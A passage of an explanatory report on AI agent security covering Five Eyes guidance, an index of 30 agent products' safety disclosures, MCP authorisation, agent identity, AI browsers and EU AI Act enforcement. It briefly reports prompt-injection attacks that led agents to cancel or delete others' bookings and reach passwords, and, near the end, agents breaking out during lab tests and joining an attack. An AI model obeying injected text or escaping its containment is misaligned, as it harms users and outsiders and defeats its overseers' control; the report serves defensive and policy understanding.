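It can also be hard to tell beforehand which tasks are low-risk. Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class, a task most people would consider low-risk. The danger came from what the booking system allowed, so an organisation has to assess the tools as well as the task.

### Is agent security just cyber security?

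The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should manage agents within their existing security programmes. AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, so they face many of the same threats as other systems. Security teams already know how to restrict access, monitor systems and respond to incidents. A separate discipline for AI would risk duplicating that work, or leaving gaps where each team assumes the other is responsible.

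The incidents give this argument a good deal of support. An expired domain let data out of Agentforce, a missing ownership check let an agent cancel a stranger's booking, and the attacker who altered Cline used a stolen publishing credential. A competent security team could have prevented all three failures without knowing anything about language models.

But ordinary security addresses only part of the problem. Access controls can't distinguish an agent's request prompted by Dana from one prompted by a stranger's email, and the UK agency that co-wrote the guide had warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

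Testing is also less dependable for agents. A security team can usually confirm a fix by repeating the attack, but an agent may respond differently to the same text, and an attacker can reword it. The agencies acknowledge that current evaluations may miss critical problems, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, and that rules designed for people don't always work for agents.

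The guide also omits harm to outsiders. Its five scenarios cover damage to the organisation that runs the agent, its data or its customers, which company security programmes already exist to protect. But the person who lost a place in the gym class had no connection with Andrew's agent, and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. A company could protect its own systems well and still run an agent that harms other people, unless it also limits and monitors what the agent does outside those systems.

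### What 30 products disclosed

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the best public comparison between the advice and actual products. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then checked them against other lists. To be included, a product had to act with some independence, pursue complex goals, be able to change things on a computer, and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be public, usable without programming, and suitable for general work, and it needed a high search volume, many GitHub stars, or a prominent or highly valued developer. Thirty products qualified: 12 chat products, five browser agents, and 13 business platforms.

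Seven researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, using only public documents, demonstrations and replies from the companies. Each researcher handled the same fields for all 30 products to keep the standard consistent, and another person reviewed every entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies responded with substantive comments.

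Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, for a total of 240 entries. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (about 8%). The companies were generally much more willing to describe their products than to explain how they had tested or contained them.

The gaps were largest for business platforms, at 66%, and smallest for chat products, at 44%. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's product each had information in only one. Four products had a system card (a published safety report) for the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two. Nine products documented a sandbox or similar isolation, and most of them were coding tools or browser agents.

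By contrast, 20 products supported MCP, a standard way to connect agents to tools. That is more than twice the number whose companies described a way to contain the agent. The gap is partly due to marketing, because customers choose products by what they connect to, and a company gains little by advertising how it restricts its agent.

The researchers wrote "none found" when they saw no public information about a safeguard, and "none" only when they confirmed that it was absent. A "none found" entry therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Companies may test their agents privately, and some have reason not to publish details that would help an attacker. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results.

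A full set of entries also doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Claude Code had the most complete record of the 30, and Rehberger still found attacks that worked on it in auto mode. Disclosure mainly gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic's published figures let them see how badly its 2025 safeguards did against stronger attacks, which they can't do for a company that publishes nothing.

Business platforms have a further difficulty because two companies share responsibility for each agent. The platform's maker doesn't know what a customer will connect the agent to, and the customer can't inspect the model. Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Seven of the 13 platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but did not describe a sandbox. The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to define who is legally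 accountable for an agent, which on these platforms may depend on the agent's settings.

The index describes products as of December 31, 2025, before most of the government guidance existed, so it can't show whether companies followed the Five Eyes advice. If someone repeats the count, the index can serve as a baseline.

### Authorisation, identity and AI browsers

Some practices did change. MCP's first version had no standard way for a server to check whether a user had authorised an agent. A revision in March 2025 added one based on OAuth, which lets an app use someone's account at another service without their password by giving the app a token, a digital pass with limited permissions. In June, another revision tied each token to a particular server. If Dana installs a malicious weather tool, it can't reuse the token it receives to open the calendar.

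These rules deal with stolen and misdirected access, one of the privilege risks in the Five Eyes guidance. They don't help when the agent is misled. If a stranger's invitation causes Dana's agent to delete Friday's meetings, the calendar server still receives a valid token and a properly formed request. The 2025 revisions left authorisation optional, so a product that supports MCP may not use authorisation.

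Agents also need to identify themselves to websites. ChatGPT agent was the only product in the index that signed its web requests. OpenAI's software signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT agent. A site could then give agents narrower permissions than people, or block them from certain pages.

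Most products offered much less. Seven of the 30 products published stable technical details that a website could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. The company Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past systems designed to block bots. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant", so rules written for automated crawlers shouldn't apply. That argument is reasonable for reading a public page but weaker when the agent logs in or buys something, because the site's operator then has reasons to know who or what is acting.

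A signature shows where a request came from, but not whether the user wanted it. If Andrew's assistant had signed its requests, the gym could have seen that an agent cancelled the stranger's place, but its software would still have allowed the cancellation. A permanent identity also gives attackers new credentials to steal. OWASP warns that someone with an agent's credentials could use its access directly for a long time, bypassing the conversation and the safeguards built into it.

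The Five Eyes agencies want every agent inside a company to have its own identity and keys, so that logs distinguish its actions from Dana's. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos described the available systems as "emerging but immature" and said many were proprietary and incomplete. NIST's February programme included research on agent identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October.

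In December 2025, Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being. Its analysts worried that the browsers could send open tabs and browsing history to an AI company's servers, and that injected instructions could make the agents take harmful actions. A browser agent often has the whole lethal trifecta by default, since it is logged in to the user's accounts, reads any page it visits and can submit forms.

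A year later, the case for blocking every AI browser is weaker. Anthropic's extension, running on Opus 5, resisted all the attacks in its 2026 test. But Zenity's attack on Comet that year reached users' files and passwords, and the index had found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent. A company could now reasonably allow one browser agent and block another, as long as it has safety evidence for the one it allows and keeps it away from important accounts.

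### What the law requires

None of this guidance is binding. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes its standards as industry-led, and the Five Eyes agencies can only make recommendations. But existing law still applies to agents. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet didn't identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site, and sued in 2025.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, whose duties for companies that make general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Lawfare's *How Much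 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

These duties fall on whoever makes the model, and do little about businesses that give agents too much access. The Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with certain AI systems. In the index, 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of disclosing this by default, and business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers.

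The summer's break-ins were the AI Office's first difficult case. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and asked them about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats these details from Euronews and quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that AI "must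 remain under human direction, oversight and control".

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. As of December 6, the Commission had not opened either one. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

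Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems easier to defend for the research model that OpenAI never intended to release than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and was already on sale.
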